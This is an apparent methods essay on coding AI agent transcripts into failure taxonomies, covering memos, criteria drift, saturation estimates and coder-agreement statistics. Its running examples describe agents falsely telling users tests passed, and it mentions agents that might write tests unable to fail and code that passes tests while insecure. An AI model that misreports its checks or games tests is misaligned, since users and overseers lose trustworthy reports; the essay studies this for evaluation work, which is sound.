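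Birks and colleagues advise giving every memo a title, a date and references to related memos. They warn against worrying too much about types of memo. Their lead researcher eventually concluded, in a memo about memos, that the distinctions between types were arbitrary.

Here is a decision memo that changes the company's entry:

> *Memo 31: Edits that cannot affect a test* (R.K., 14 May). This memo changes version 2 of "Claims a check that was not done" (see memos 18 and 27). In run 7731, all the tests passed at step 40. At step 42, the agent corrected a spelling mistake in a comment and then told the user that the tests pass. I marked this as an unsupported claim because the source code changed after the last test. D.L. did not mark it. I now think D.L. is right, because the earlier result still supports the claim. We considered ignoring all small edits, but a single-character edit in run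 3077 broke the program. We are instead changing "after the last change to the source code" to "after the last change that could alter how the program behaves". Edits to comments do not count, but an edit does count if a coder would have to run the program to find out whether it matters. We need to recode the 22 incidents we marked because of an edit after the last test.

An outsider who had only versions 2 and 3 of the codebook would see that the boundary had moved. With the memo, the outsider also learns which run prompted the change, who disagreed and what the team rejected. The outsider can then dispute the reasoning, and could object, for example, that some programming tools run examples written inside comments, so editing a comment can occasionally change a test result.

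One category boundary in *AgentRx* would benefit from a memo like this. The paper's category list has "misinterpretation of tool output", but the checklist calls the same category "misinterpretation of tool output / handoff failure" and explicitly includes cases where the agent considered only part of the output. A reader can't tell from the two wordings alone which cases prompted the broader one.

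A small team can keep a full record of how its codebook developed. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026), an interview study, kept its codes, memos, decision rules and successive codebooks on one shared online board. Each researcher spent roughly 20 hours coding and another 10 developing the theory.

Memos can still mislead, because people are good at justifying what they have already decided. The lead researcher in Borneo wondered in one memo whether the explanations reflected a real interpretation or an attempt to make everything fit. Dating memos helps, because a reason written down on the day of a decision is better evidence than one reconstructed months later. In *Memoing in qualitative research*, a follow-up with the same main title as the earlier paper, Birks, Chapman and Francis (2025) argue that memos are more complete than an audit trail because they preserve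 the thinking behind each decision. They also argue that researchers should not hand memo writing over to AI, although a chatbot can suggest other ways of looking at the data. Their advice comes from experience, and they did not test it.

### When reading changes the standard

Memo 31 records a change that the coders noticed, but a coder's standard can also shift without anyone noticing. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading language model outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria, which they changed or refined as they went.

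This is a good reason not to finalise a codebook before reading. It also means that a coder's early and late labels may follow different rules, even if the labels look consistent. One participant gave an output a bad grade to match earlier grades, without believing that it was bad.

Some drift is learning, as in memo 31, but some may only be a reaction to the latest batch. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some themes became less common in participants' criteria once participants reviewed actual outputs. The study suggests that concrete examples may have narrowed their attention, but it does not establish how much of the drift was a real change in standards. A coder who spends a week on runs with missing tests might likewise pay less attention to other failures.

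People's standards can change even when the models they judge stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes in which people compared pairs of unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly over time for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. When the researchers subtracted from each model's trend the monthly change measured on pairs without that model, the average fell to 0.19 points. Without this correction, nearly all the models would have appeared to be getting worse.

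*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar safeguard. Scientists rated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers used the change in a control idea's rating to estimate how far the scientists' standards had shifted. They could then separate that shift from any real improvement in the AI system that produced the other ideas.

Both studies concern ratings of quality, and coding transcripts for a defined failure may be less vulnerable. But the company can use the same remedy with little effort by setting aside 30 transcripts and mixing a few of them, without their old labels, into each week's reading. If the coders mark more incidents in those transcripts in week six than in week one, their standard has changed. The method works less well if the coders recognise the transcripts, as they may with long and unusual runs.

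### Freezing the codebook and recoding

At some point the team has to stop changing the definitions, give the codebook a version number and apply it to every transcript, including those used to develop it. Otherwise a failure may seem to become more common partway through the sample only because the coders widened its definition.

How much the coders have to reread depends on whether a change narrows or widens a code. Memo 31 narrows one, so they only have to recheck the labels they have already assigned with it. If the company instead widened the code to include claims of having read a file, the new cases could be in any transcript, including those with no marks. Widening a definition late in the work therefore requires a lot of rereading. Husain describes a tool that reduces this labour by having a model check earlier records whenever the reviewer finds a new pattern.

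Jarmak advises keeping the original labels when definitions change, so that readers can see the effect of the revision. Revising a category's definition also invalidates earlier measurements of coder agreement on it, because the coders were applying a different definition. If coders find a new kind of failure after the codebook is frozen, they can label it "other", write a memo and leave it for the next version.

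### How two research teams did it

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds the MAST taxonomy from 150 transcripts of five multi-agent systems. The researchers chose the systems and the tasks, programming and mathematics, to get a variety of failures. Six experts labelled what went wrong, compared the labels across systems and wrote memos, stopping when further transcripts gave them no new failure modes.

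Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this stage, and the transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines. Twenty hours allows 48 minutes per transcript if the experts divided the 150 transcripts evenly, but only eight minutes if every expert read them all, which would have meant skimming.

The team then tested a preliminary version of the taxonomy. Three annotators separately labelled five randomly chosen transcripts, met to settle their disagreements, and revised the taxonomy by rewriting definitions and adding, removing or merging failure modes. They did this three times, with 15 transcripts in all, and finished with a high agreement score. The final version has 14 failure modes in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The annotators then applied it unchanged to transcripts from two systems they had not used before.

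MAST gives each mode a one-sentence definition and at least one example with commentary. The definitions include no rules for when not to use a mode, which the company's coders would need. In run 1840, for example, the agent said that all tests passed when its command had found no tests. "No or incomplete verification" could apply because the agent omitted a proper check, "incorrect verification" because it covers inadequate checks, and "reasoning-action mismatch" because it covers a gap between an agent's reasoning and its actions. None of the 14 modes is specifically about a false report. Cemri and colleagues published written justifications with their human labels, so readers can see how annotators handled particular cases. But in describing the three rounds, they do not identify which modes they merged or removed.

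The categories also reflect the team's purpose. Cemri and colleagues write that their failure modes emerged from the data without hypotheses fixed in advance, but also that they focused on failures that better system design, coordination or verification could reduce. That focus makes sense for people who build such systems, but a team with another purpose could have derived a different taxonomy from the same transcripts.

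For *AgentRx*, three annotators coded failed runs from a customer-service benchmark, Flash and Magentic-One. In the first phase they marked every failure, including those from which the agent recovered. In the second they identified the critical failure in each run. They ended with nine categories:

- failing to follow instructions or the plan
- inventing information
- making an invalid tool call
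- misreading tool output
- misunderstanding the user's intent
- proceeding with too little information from the user
- facing a request that no available tool can fulfil
- running into a safety or access block
- suffering a system failure

Marking every failure first seems to have helped. An invalid tool call was not the critical failure in any of the 125 runs from the three original sources, so a taxonomy based only on critical failures might have had no category for it. But an invalid tool call was the critical failure in one of the 45 runs that the annotators later coded under the frozen definitions.

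Those 45 runs came from the MAST data and Who&When, five from each of nine settings. The published percentages account for 44 of the 45 runs, but this is limited evidence that the categories, which were developed on other runs, fit well. Two broad categories, failing to follow the plan and misreading tool output, account for 30 of the runs, and broad categories will fit most things. Some of the runs also came from the same collection as the original Magentic-One runs. A count of how often annotators wanted a label that the codebook lacked would be more informative. A team could collect this as it codes, because the checklist has a tenth option, "inconclusive", with space for a new label.

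### One expert or several coders

Husain and Shankar recommend that, ideally, a single expert in the product's subject should annotate the transcripts and make the decisions, a role they call "benevolent dictator". The main advantage is speed. The MAST annotators spent about ten hours resolving disagreements over 15 transcripts, or about 40 minutes per transcript, on top of labelling time. A single expert can also keep the categories coherent, whereas a committee may settle on vague wording that everyone can accept.

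A single coder may leave their rules unwritten. In the company's example, R.K. would have had no reason to write memo 31 if D.L. had not labelled run 7731 differently. Jarmak treats repeated disagreement as evidence about the taxonomy. If two qualified reviewers keep disagreeing about whether the same cases are planning failures or retrieval failures, for instance, the definitions may depend on information missing from the transcripts. An expert working alone would choose one label or the other and might never discover the problem. Criteria drift is also harder to notice without a second set of labels.

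A single expert is probably enough for a developer who wants to find and fix faults in one product. But the company also wants to count its failures, so other people must be able to apply the definitions. A reasonable compromise is to let one expert decide what goes into the codebook and have a second person, who did not help write it, apply each new version alone to a small sample. This keeps decisions quick and still reveals rules the expert hasn't written down.

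### Does the procedure improve the system?

There is very little controlled evidence that building a failure taxonomy from local transcripts improves an agent. Jarmak reviewed research on coding agents and found one observational study and one practitioner's method that support the procedure, but neither shows an improvement in a controlled test. The common advice to start with about 100 transcripts is also untested. Jarmak's own experience favours reading local transcripts. An early taxonomy for one project missed the failures that dominated its transcripts, and a later revision came from annotating them. The published files do not include the annotations, so other people can't reproduce the counts.

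Cemri and colleagues come closest to an experiment. After finding common failures in ChatDev, a group of agents that imitates a software company, they made two changes. One clarified the agents' roles and gave senior agents the final decision. The other sent work back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer approved it, up to a fixed limit. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the first change and to 40.6% with the second.

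Those percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks. Even if the second change broke no task that had worked before, its gain of five tasks would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). On HumanEval, a standard coding test, the score went from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%.

They also changed a system that solves math problems and tested it six times on 200 problems. With GPT-4, a better prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but a redesigned team of agents reached only 85.5%, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes produced statistically significant gains of four to five percentage points.

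Each comparison is between a changed system and an unchanged one. The results suggest that reading transcripts can lead to useful repairs, but an engineer who had read ten failed runs and written no codebook might have made the same changes. To find out what the codebook adds, researchers could give two teams the same agent and number of hours, then compare the repaired agents on new tasks. One team would build a taxonomy and use it to choose repairs, while the other would read transcripts and fix whatever it noticed. Jarmak recommends the codebook procedure without such evidence, arguing that it lets others audit how a team got from its transcripts to its categories.

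## When have enough transcripts been read?

MAST and *AgentRx* report reading transcripts until further ones revealed no new failure modes. Qualitative researchers call this saturation. The word can mean that coders have run out of new codes, that they fully understand the codes they have, or that a theory is complete. These three points can come at very different times.

### Kinds of saturation

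Glaser and Strauss introduced theoretical saturation in 1967. An analyst has saturated a category when further data reveal no new properties of it. The idea depends on theoretical sampling, in which the analyst chooses new data that might change the category. For "claims a check that was not done", an engineer would keep reading transcripts chosen this way until they found nothing new about when and why agents make the false claim.

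Many researchers outside grounded theory use the term "saturation" more loosely. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017) distinguish two kinds in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*. Code saturation is the point where no new issues turn up and the codebook begins to stabilise. Meaning saturation is the point where further data add no new dimensions or nuances to the issues already in the codebook.

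Run 7731, with its late edit to a comment, changed a code's definition but added no new code, so a tally of new codes would have missed the change.

*AgentRx* calls its stopping point theoretical saturation, but it describes code saturation, the point where new transcripts introduce no new kinds of failure. It gives no number of transcripts for the test. Code saturation is enough for a first list of what goes wrong. A team that wants to count failures also needs meaning saturation, because the counts will keep changing until the definitions are settled.

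### What the interview studies counted

The best-known numbers come from Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*. They analysed interviews with 60 women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, and recorded the state of their codebook after every six. The first six interviews produced 80 of the 109 codes used for Ghana (73%), and the next six brought the total to 100 (92%). The Nigerian interviews added five codes, only one of which was new in substance. Definitions took longer to settle, with 15 of the 36 revisions made after the twelfth interview.

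Hennink and colleagues studied 25 interviews with patients of an HIV clinic in Atlanta. They reached code saturation after nine interviews but needed 16 to 24 for meaning saturation. According to Braun and Clarke's *To saturate or not to saturate?*, common codes for concrete matters needed nine interviews or fewer, while rare codes for abstract ideas needed 16 to 24, and some never reached meaning saturation.

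Both studies measured progress against the total number of codes in the finished analysis. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, point out that any dataset judged this way reaches 100% eventually, whatever the researchers would have found in further interviews. They propose a calculation that analysts can make while they are still reading. It has three settings:

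- The base size is the number of interviews that supply the starting total of codes.
- The run length is the number of later interviews that the analyst checks together for new codes.
- The new-information threshold is the largest acceptable ratio of new codes in a run to codes in the base.

In the paper's invented example, the base is the first four interviews, which produce 17, 8, 5 and 7 new codes, 37 in total. The run length is two and the threshold is 5%. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven codes, and 7/37 is 19%, so reading continues. Interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%). Interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%), so the analyst stops and reports saturation at interview 6, with two more interviews to confirm it. The example continues to interview 20, and by stopping early the analyst would have missed four more codes that appear after interview 12.

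Guest, Namey and Chen then tested the method on 10,000 random resamples from each of three real studies. With the same settings, the median stopping point for 40 men who were very similar to each other was six interviews, which contained 78% of the study's codes. For a more varied group of 60 women in Kenya and South Africa, the median was nine interviews, which contained only 64% of the codes. The strictest rule, which required three interviews in a row with no new codes, raised the second group's median to 16 interviews, but about a quarter of the codes were still missing.

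New codes can keep appearing long after most have been found. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi et al., 2024) examined five studies with 30 to 70 interviews each. The researchers in each study had used 90% of their codes by interview 15 to 23, but first used the last code in or near the final interview. In most of the studies, about half or more of the late codes each applied to only one interview. In one study, which combined patients with two unrelated conditions, 69% of the late codes were additions to the original codebook, compared with 18% to 27% in the others.

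### Why twelve interviews are not twelve transcripts

Guest, Bunce and Johnson warned that their result depended on asking similar people the same questions. If the questions changed, they wrote, saturation would be "a moving target". Other researchers have ignored the warning. Braun and Clarke mention a study of videos that treated twelve as the minimum sample for saturation and cited Guest, Bunce and Johnson's interview study in support.

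The number is even less suitable for agent transcripts. An interviewee who answers every question in the guide touches on most of the study's topics, so six interviews could produce 80 codes. A transcript covers one task and may contain no failure. *AgentRx*'s annotators marked about 1.3 failures per failed run for two of their three systems. At that rate, six failed runs would contain about eight failures, too few to produce 80 failure codes.

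Interview themes are also often widely shared. Guest, Namey and Chen cite a calculation that interviewing six people gives a more than 99% chance of hearing a theme shared by 55% of the population. A failure that occurs in 5% of runs has only a 26% chance of appearing in six random transcripts.

Transcripts from many models and tasks are more like a mixture of several populations than a single one. A company might stop finding new failure codes in transcripts of small repairs in one programming language and still know little about how its agent fails when it has to design a database.

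### Stopping rules for transcripts

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs and the analyst reads *n* runs at random, the chance of missing it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, an analyst who reads 100 transcripts has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of never seeing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the analyst has to read about 298 transcripts.

| Random transcripts read | Chance of missing a failure in 1% of runs | Chance of missing a failure in 5% of runs | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of appearing |
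|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 14% of runs |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 3% of runs |
| 298 | 5% | Almost zero | 1% of runs |

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend reviewing at least 100 transcripts and continuing until new transcripts stop revealing new failure modes or changing the definitions of existing ones. They don't specify how many transcripts without such changes are enough. If the company chose 20, a failure that affects one run in 20 would still have a 36% chance of not appearing in them. The minimum of 100 protects the company much more, since the same failure would almost certainly appear at least once in 100 random transcripts.

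Even 100 transcripts are too few if there are many rare failures. If ten unrelated failure modes each occur in 1% of runs, a random sample of 100 will miss between three and four of them on average, and the chance of finding all ten is about 1%.

Husain and Shankar's workflow makes saturation harder to judge. After a person annotates the first 30 transcripts, an AI agent searches the rest for similar failures. This is a good way to fill out definitions, but transcripts chosen because they resemble known failures will contain few new kinds of failure. The company should test for saturation on a random batch instead.

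*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) used a numerical rule. It studied "silent failures", in which an agent's code passes the available tests but contains a security flaw. Seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, attempted 150 tasks and produced 1,030 usable transcripts. Automatic checks flagged 252 of them, and manual review confirmed 170 silent failures. The first author coded these and considered the coding complete when two consecutive batches of 50 transcripts produced no new codes. The ten resulting codes fall into three categories: the agent left out a necessary protection, added an inadequate one, or introduced a new vulnerability.

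How demanding this rule is depends on whether the batches contained only confirmed failures or came from all 1,030 transcripts, and the paper's description allows either reading. Among 100 random confirmed failures, a code that covers 3% of silent failures would have about a 95% chance of appearing. Among 100 random transcripts, only about 17 would be confirmed failures, and the same code would have about a 40% chance of appearing. These percentages are only a guide, because the researchers did not sample at random. They devoted their third round of tasks to underrepresented patterns, which makes a lack of new codes somewhat more convincing.

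The rule is also easier to meet with broad codes. "Weak mitigation" covers 36 of the 170 cases, including a file-path check that an attacker could get around, a list of permitted commands that still allowed injection, and a sandbox with loose filters. A team that gave each of these its own code would probably have kept finding new codes for longer. Guest, Bunce and Johnson call this the "lumper-splitter problem". It makes a claim of saturation hard to interpret without seeing how detailed the codes are.

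*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows, on a much larger collection, that it takes more transcripts to find every detailed label than every broad category. The researchers labeled 3,211 failed runs using a taxonomy of 6 broad categories, 11 subcategories and 26 detailed labels. They then drew random samples of different sizes and counted how many of the categories and labels appeared in each. Samples of 50 runs contained every category and subcategory, but only 80.8% of the detailed labels on average. That share rose to 91.9% with 200 runs, 95.4% with 500 and 99.2% with 2,000. The rarest labels included sycophancy and refusal to revise an answer, which a developer might care about a great deal.

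The researchers conclude that a small sample is enough for a usable set of broad categories. Their test doesn't quite support this, because it measures how quickly a sample includes examples of already defined categories. An analyst who saw one example of a category among 50 transcripts might not have recognised it as a category. The test also can't detect failures missing from the full taxonomy.

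Lu and colleagues automated the stopping decision, and they suggest that a better rule would also consider how many examples each category has and whether the relationships between categories are stable.

### Estimating what is still missing

A rule based only on the last 20 or 100 transcripts leaves out useful information from the earlier ones. If many categories have only one example, there are probably others that the coders haven't seen yet. Statisticians have developed this idea into methods for estimating how many categories are still unseen. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) mentions applications to Alpine plants, butterflies and the number of words Shakespeare knew.

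Suppose the company has coded 200 failures into 14 categories. Six categories have one example each and three have two. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will belong to a new category is the number of categories seen once, *f*₁, divided by the number of failures, *n*:

*f*₁/*n* = 6/200 = 3%.

This works because if you shuffle the 200 failures, the last one will be the first of its kind only if it belongs to one of the six categories with a single example. The chance of that is 6 in 200. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the estimator during his wartime work on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

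The 3% is the estimated share of failures in all unseen categories combined. The estimate is rough because it rests on six cases, and its approximate 95% interval runs from nearly zero to about 6%.

The Chao1 estimator addresses a different question, the number of categories. It also uses *f*₂, the number seen exactly twice:

14 + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 14 + 36/6 = 20.

Chao1 gives a lower bound on the total number of categories, as *The Rest is Silence* (2025) emphasises in applying it to music. The company has therefore probably found no more than about 70% of its failure categories, although those account for roughly 97% of its failures. Both estimates can hold because the missing categories are rare. If six of them share 3% of failures, each accounts for an average of one failure in 200.

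A third formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, helps the company decide whether to continue. If it codes *m* more failures and *t* = *m*/*n*, it can expect to find

*t f*₁ − *t*² *f*₂ + *t*³ *f*₃ − …

new categories. For 50 more failures, *t* is 0.25 and the answer is about 1.3. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that this estimator performs well up to a doubling of the sample and can become unstable beyond that.

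The Good–Turing and Good–Toulmin calculations assume that failures are independent random draws from one unchanging population. Guest, Namey and Chen reject probability-based methods for most interview research because researchers rarely choose participants at random. The company can draw transcripts at random, but it still has to account for repeated failures in one run and repeated attempts at one task. It could do this by counting each category once per task and using tasks as the sample.

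Two of Bai and colleagues' ten codes appear only once among the 170 failures, so the Good–Turing estimate is 2/170, or 1.2%. No code appears exactly twice, so the basic Chao1 formula would divide by zero. A common correction replaces the added term with *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)), which gives an estimate of one unseen code and a total of 11. But 107 of the 170 failures come from 26 tasks, and on each of these at least three frameworks left the same type of vulnerability. The researchers had far fewer than 170 independent chances to find a new code, so 1.2% is probably too low.

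All these estimates also assume that coders have fixed the categories and applied them correctly. If the company merged two of its six single-example categories into larger ones, Good–Turing would fall from 3% to 2% and Chao1 from 20 to about 15, without anyone reading another transcript. One of Bai and colleagues' single-example codes, "ambiguous repair intent", marks a case whose effect on security they could not determine. Leaving it out would halve the estimate of what was missing. The company should therefore freeze its codebook and recode the sample before calculating any estimates.

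### The objection from interpretive research

Braun and Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, in which themes come from the researcher's interpretation and codes can change throughout the work. They argue that saturation makes little sense for this kind of research. If meaning depends on what a researcher brings to the data, a new reading is always possible, and researchers must judge when to stop based on the purpose of the analysis. Braun and Clarke also suspect that many researchers choose a sample size for practical reasons and then claim saturation to justify it.

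They accept that saturation is coherent for research that applies a codebook and measures agreement between coders. The company's taxonomy fits that description because it is meant to list failures that other people can recognise and count. For example, whether a relevant test ran after the last edit is largely a matter of fact, even if coders occasionally argue about which tests are relevant.

Guest, Bunce and Johnson admit that they could find more themes in their interviews, but think it unlikely that the same analysts would do so with the same methods and aims. The company can similarly say that its coders have stopped finding new failure modes at a stated level of detail, although other coders might find more.

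Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis*, offer some evidence that they would. The researchers merged the codes that four people and four versions of a language model had assigned to 127 chat messages. Even a version told to produce an excessive number of codes covered only 78.7% of the merged codebook, on a measure that gives more weight to codes found by several coders. The measure is also lenient, since a version that had read an unrelated conversation still scored 35.6%, perhaps because some codes are vague enough to fit almost any discussion.

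When R.K. has read 50 transcripts without finding anything new, the company can check the result by asking someone who hasn't seen the codebook to code the same 50. If that person finds failures R.K. missed, R.K. may be tired, or may have stopped looking for anything the codebook doesn't mention.

Braun and Clarke's objection does apply to the more interpretive parts of a taxonomy. Bai and colleagues connect all their categories through "security-compliance decoupling", meaning that an agent can appear to meet a task's requirements without making the code secure. Reading another 100 transcripts without finding a new code would not show that this idea best explains the failures.

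### When the model, tools or tasks change

A claim of saturation applies only to the system and tasks that produced the transcripts. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends analyzing at least 100 new transcripts after every model change, prompt update, new feature or major fix.

In Bai and colleagues' study, some failures appeared mostly or only with certain tasks or tools. They found the code for a completely missing protection mostly in tasks based on vulnerabilities in real projects, and their first round included no such tasks. Two of the seven frameworks accounted for every case in which a vulnerability entered at the design stage and then passed through implementation and review. Because all seven frameworks used the same model, the study can't show whether its ten codes would be enough for another model. They may not be, since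 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute noticed different problems in different models on the same hacking tasks.

Fixing a failure can also make a taxonomy out of date. If the company requires its agent to run a test before reporting success, the agent may start writing tests that can't fail. The original failure would become rarer, and the codebook might have no entry for the new one.

The Nigerian interviews added few codes, which suggests that a change doesn't always require a new taxonomy. The company could apply its frozen codebook to 100 random transcripts from the new system and count the failures that fit no existing code. If there are none, it can be about 95% confident that such failures affect at most 3% of runs, provided the coders would have recognised them.

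Between full reviews, hamel.dev suggests reading 10 to 20 transcripts a week. If the company read 15 a week at random, a new failure in 5% of runs would have a 54% chance of appearing in the first week and a 95% chance within four weeks. A failure in 1% of runs would have only a 45% chance of appearing within four weeks. hamel.dev advises focusing on outliers, such as very long conversations and sessions with many retries, which may reveal some problems sooner. But a search for outliers would probably have missed the engineer's first example, so some of each week's transcripts should still be chosen at random.

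## How is agreement between coders measured, and what does a high score show?

The company wants other people to be able to use its codebook, so it has to test whether two people who apply it separately assign the same labels. Suppose R.K. and D.L. read the same 100 random transcripts without conferring, and each marks the ones that show the failure "claims a check that was not done".

| | D.L. marks the run | D.L. does not mark it |
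|---|---|---|
| R.K. marks the run | 4 | 3 |
| R.K. does not mark it | 3 | 90 |

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of transcripts that both coders label the same way, here 94%. Most of that agreement comes from the 90% of transcripts in which neither coder saw the failure. Someone who answered "no" every time without opening a transcript would still agree with R.K. on 93%.

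Cohen's κ corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Each coder marked 7% of the runs. If they had handed out those marks at random, both would have marked the same run 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of the time, and both would have left it unmarked 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 87%, and

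κ = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54.

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. R.K. and D.L.'s agreement was a little over halfway between chance and perfect.

Now suppose the failure is much more common. Both coders mark 47 runs, each marks 3 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 47. Agreement is 94% again, but chance agreement is only 50%, so κ is 0.88.

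The same two coders could have produced both results, even though six disagreements lower κ much more in the first case. If each coder independently mislabels about 3% of runs, they will disagree on about 6%, however common the failure is. But when the failure is rare, those mistakes make up a large part of what they mark. In the first case, about three of each coder's seven marks would be false alarms, compared with one or two of 50 in the second. The marks in the first case are therefore less reliable, as the lower κ indicates. Because κ depends on both the coders and the transcripts, a score from a collection full of failures may not hold in one where they are rare.

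In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models acted as coders and labelled the same set of answers. For one label, all three marked nearly every answer "false". Percent agreement was high, but κ was low because the models didn't mark the same few answers "true".

κ also hides the direction of a disagreement. Suppose R.K. marks ten runs and D.L. marks only four of those ten. Agreement is still 94% and κ is 0.55, but now D.L. is consistently stricter. McNemar's test can detect this because it looks only at the runs where the coders differ. If either coder were equally likely to be the one who marks a disputed run, a split as uneven as six to none would occur about 3% of the time. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how people and language models diagnose students' mistakes in maths tutoring, uses the test to check whether one side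 chooses "not applicable" more often. A one-sided split suggests that the coders read the rule differently, which a better definition might fix. An even split looks more like slips or hard cases. Publishing the table of counts next to κ lets readers see which it is.

### More coders and more labels

Cohen's κ compares two coders who each give every transcript one label. A team with more coders can average the κ of each pair, as *AgentRx* does, or use Fleiss' κ. Fleiss' κ is based on the share of coder pairs that agree on each transcript. If two of three coders give a transcript the same label and the third gives a different one, one of the three pairs agrees. Fleiss' κ averages these shares across transcripts and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from how often the coders as a group used each label. Every transcript needs the same number of coders, but different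 people can code different transcripts.

Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It copes with any number of coders and with gaps where someone skipped a transcript. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, which helps when a code has grades. If one coder calls a refusal mild and another calls it moderate, α can count that as a smaller disagreement than mild against total. The basic versions of the two κ statistics treat every disagreement alike. For a plain yes/no code with complete data, the choice often makes little difference. All three statistics come to 0.54 for R.K. and D.L.'s first table.

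When coders can give a run several labels, they may agree on only some of them. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels that both coders gave divided by the number that at least one of them gave. If R.K. labels a run "claims a check that was not done" and "describes an edit it never made", and D.L. gives it only the first label, the similarity is 1/2. The team can average this over all runs. But Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance, and it is undefined (0/0) when neither coder gives any label. If the team counted those runs as perfect agreement, thousands of trouble-free runs would raise the average. The company would learn more by treating each label as a separate yes/no question and calculating κ for each one.

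The agreement calculation should also include "Cannot tell". *Agreement Is Not Validity* treats "not applicable" as an ordinary label because deciding that the evidence doesn't support a diagnosis is a judgement too. Leaving those cases out would remove some of the hardest decisions and probably make the coders look better than they are.

### A score for each code, with its uncertainty

A single agreement score for a whole codebook can look acceptable even if the coders are guessing. For example, two coders might each mark one code in 90 of 100 transcripts and another code in 10, choosing the transcripts at random. The expected κ for each code is 0. But if the team pools all 200 decisions, the coders will agree on about 164 of them, or 82%. Each coder says yes in half of the pooled decisions, so chance agreement is 50% and the pooled κ is about 0.64. The pooled score is above 0 only because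 both coders know that one code is common and the other is rare.

The weakness of scores for single codes, by contrast, is that they often rest on very few cases. R.K. and D.L.'s κ of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to almost 0.9, because they applied the code to only ten runs between them. A team can estimate such an interval by bootstrapping. A program draws 100 transcripts from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. It does this many times (1,000 in *Agreement Is Not Validity*) and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

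*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate with each other, reports each label's frequency and the κ between people and a model. The calculation is the same for two people. On 40 rounds of the negotiation game, people applied the label "domain specialization" four times and the model applied it three times, with a κ of 0.53. Those figures imply that both applied the label in only two of the same rounds. If they had both applied it in three, with the same totals, κ would have been 0.84. When neither coder uses a label, κ is undefined, so a codebook's rarest codes may have no score.

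Researchers still compare κ with a cut-off, but they use different ones. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* uses 0.60 as the standard for strong agreement and adds that many texts require 0.80. *Agreement Is Not Validity* uses a threshold of 0.70, chosen in advance, and says it isn't universal. *AgentRx* calls anything from 0.8 to 1 near perfect. The same κ of 0.75 would meet the 0.60 and 0.70 cut-offs but fall short of 0.80.

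These numbers are conventions, and whether a score is good enough depends on the purpose. If the company only wants examples of false claims to help it repair its agent, a κ of 0.54 may be enough, since an engineer can throw out the bad examples by hand. If it wants to know whether a new version makes false claims in 4% of runs instead of 6%, coders can't reliably tell when three of every seven marks they make are wrong.

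### Scores from the revision stage

The best-known agreement score for an agent taxonomy is MAST's κ of 0.88. Cemri and colleagues obtained it during their three revision rounds of five transcripts each. They describe it as an average "in the final rounds", so it is based on between five and 15 transcripts, all from the collection they had used to develop the taxonomy.

After three rounds of discussion, the annotators may have shared many small rulings that aren't in the one-sentence definitions. They also kept revising until agreement was high. With only five transcripts per round, a high score can be partly luck, so a team that stops at its first good result will tend to overestimate how well its coders agree.

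The 0.88 score also covers all 14 failure modes together. Information withholding, where an agent fails to pass on something another agent needs, accounts for only 0.85% of the failures in the full MAST dataset. Five transcripts will usually contain no case of it, so the score is almost no evidence of whether coders can recognise it.

A second score, 0.79, is lower but better evidence, because it comes from people coding the two systems that weren't used to develop the taxonomy. The MAST paper gives this source in its methods section, though its introduction mentions the score alongside the LLM annotator's results. The sample was probably only six transcripts, since the human-labelled dataset has 21 and the revision rounds account for 15. The paper doesn't mention any coders from outside the team.

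For *AgentRx*, three annotators independently coded 30 failed runs, a larger sample than MAST's. The κ scores for the three pairs were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, and the paper gives the mean as 0.89. But the runs came from the same three sources that had shaped the categories. The annotators also refined the definitions after reviewing their disagreements, so the scores measure agreement on the earlier wording.

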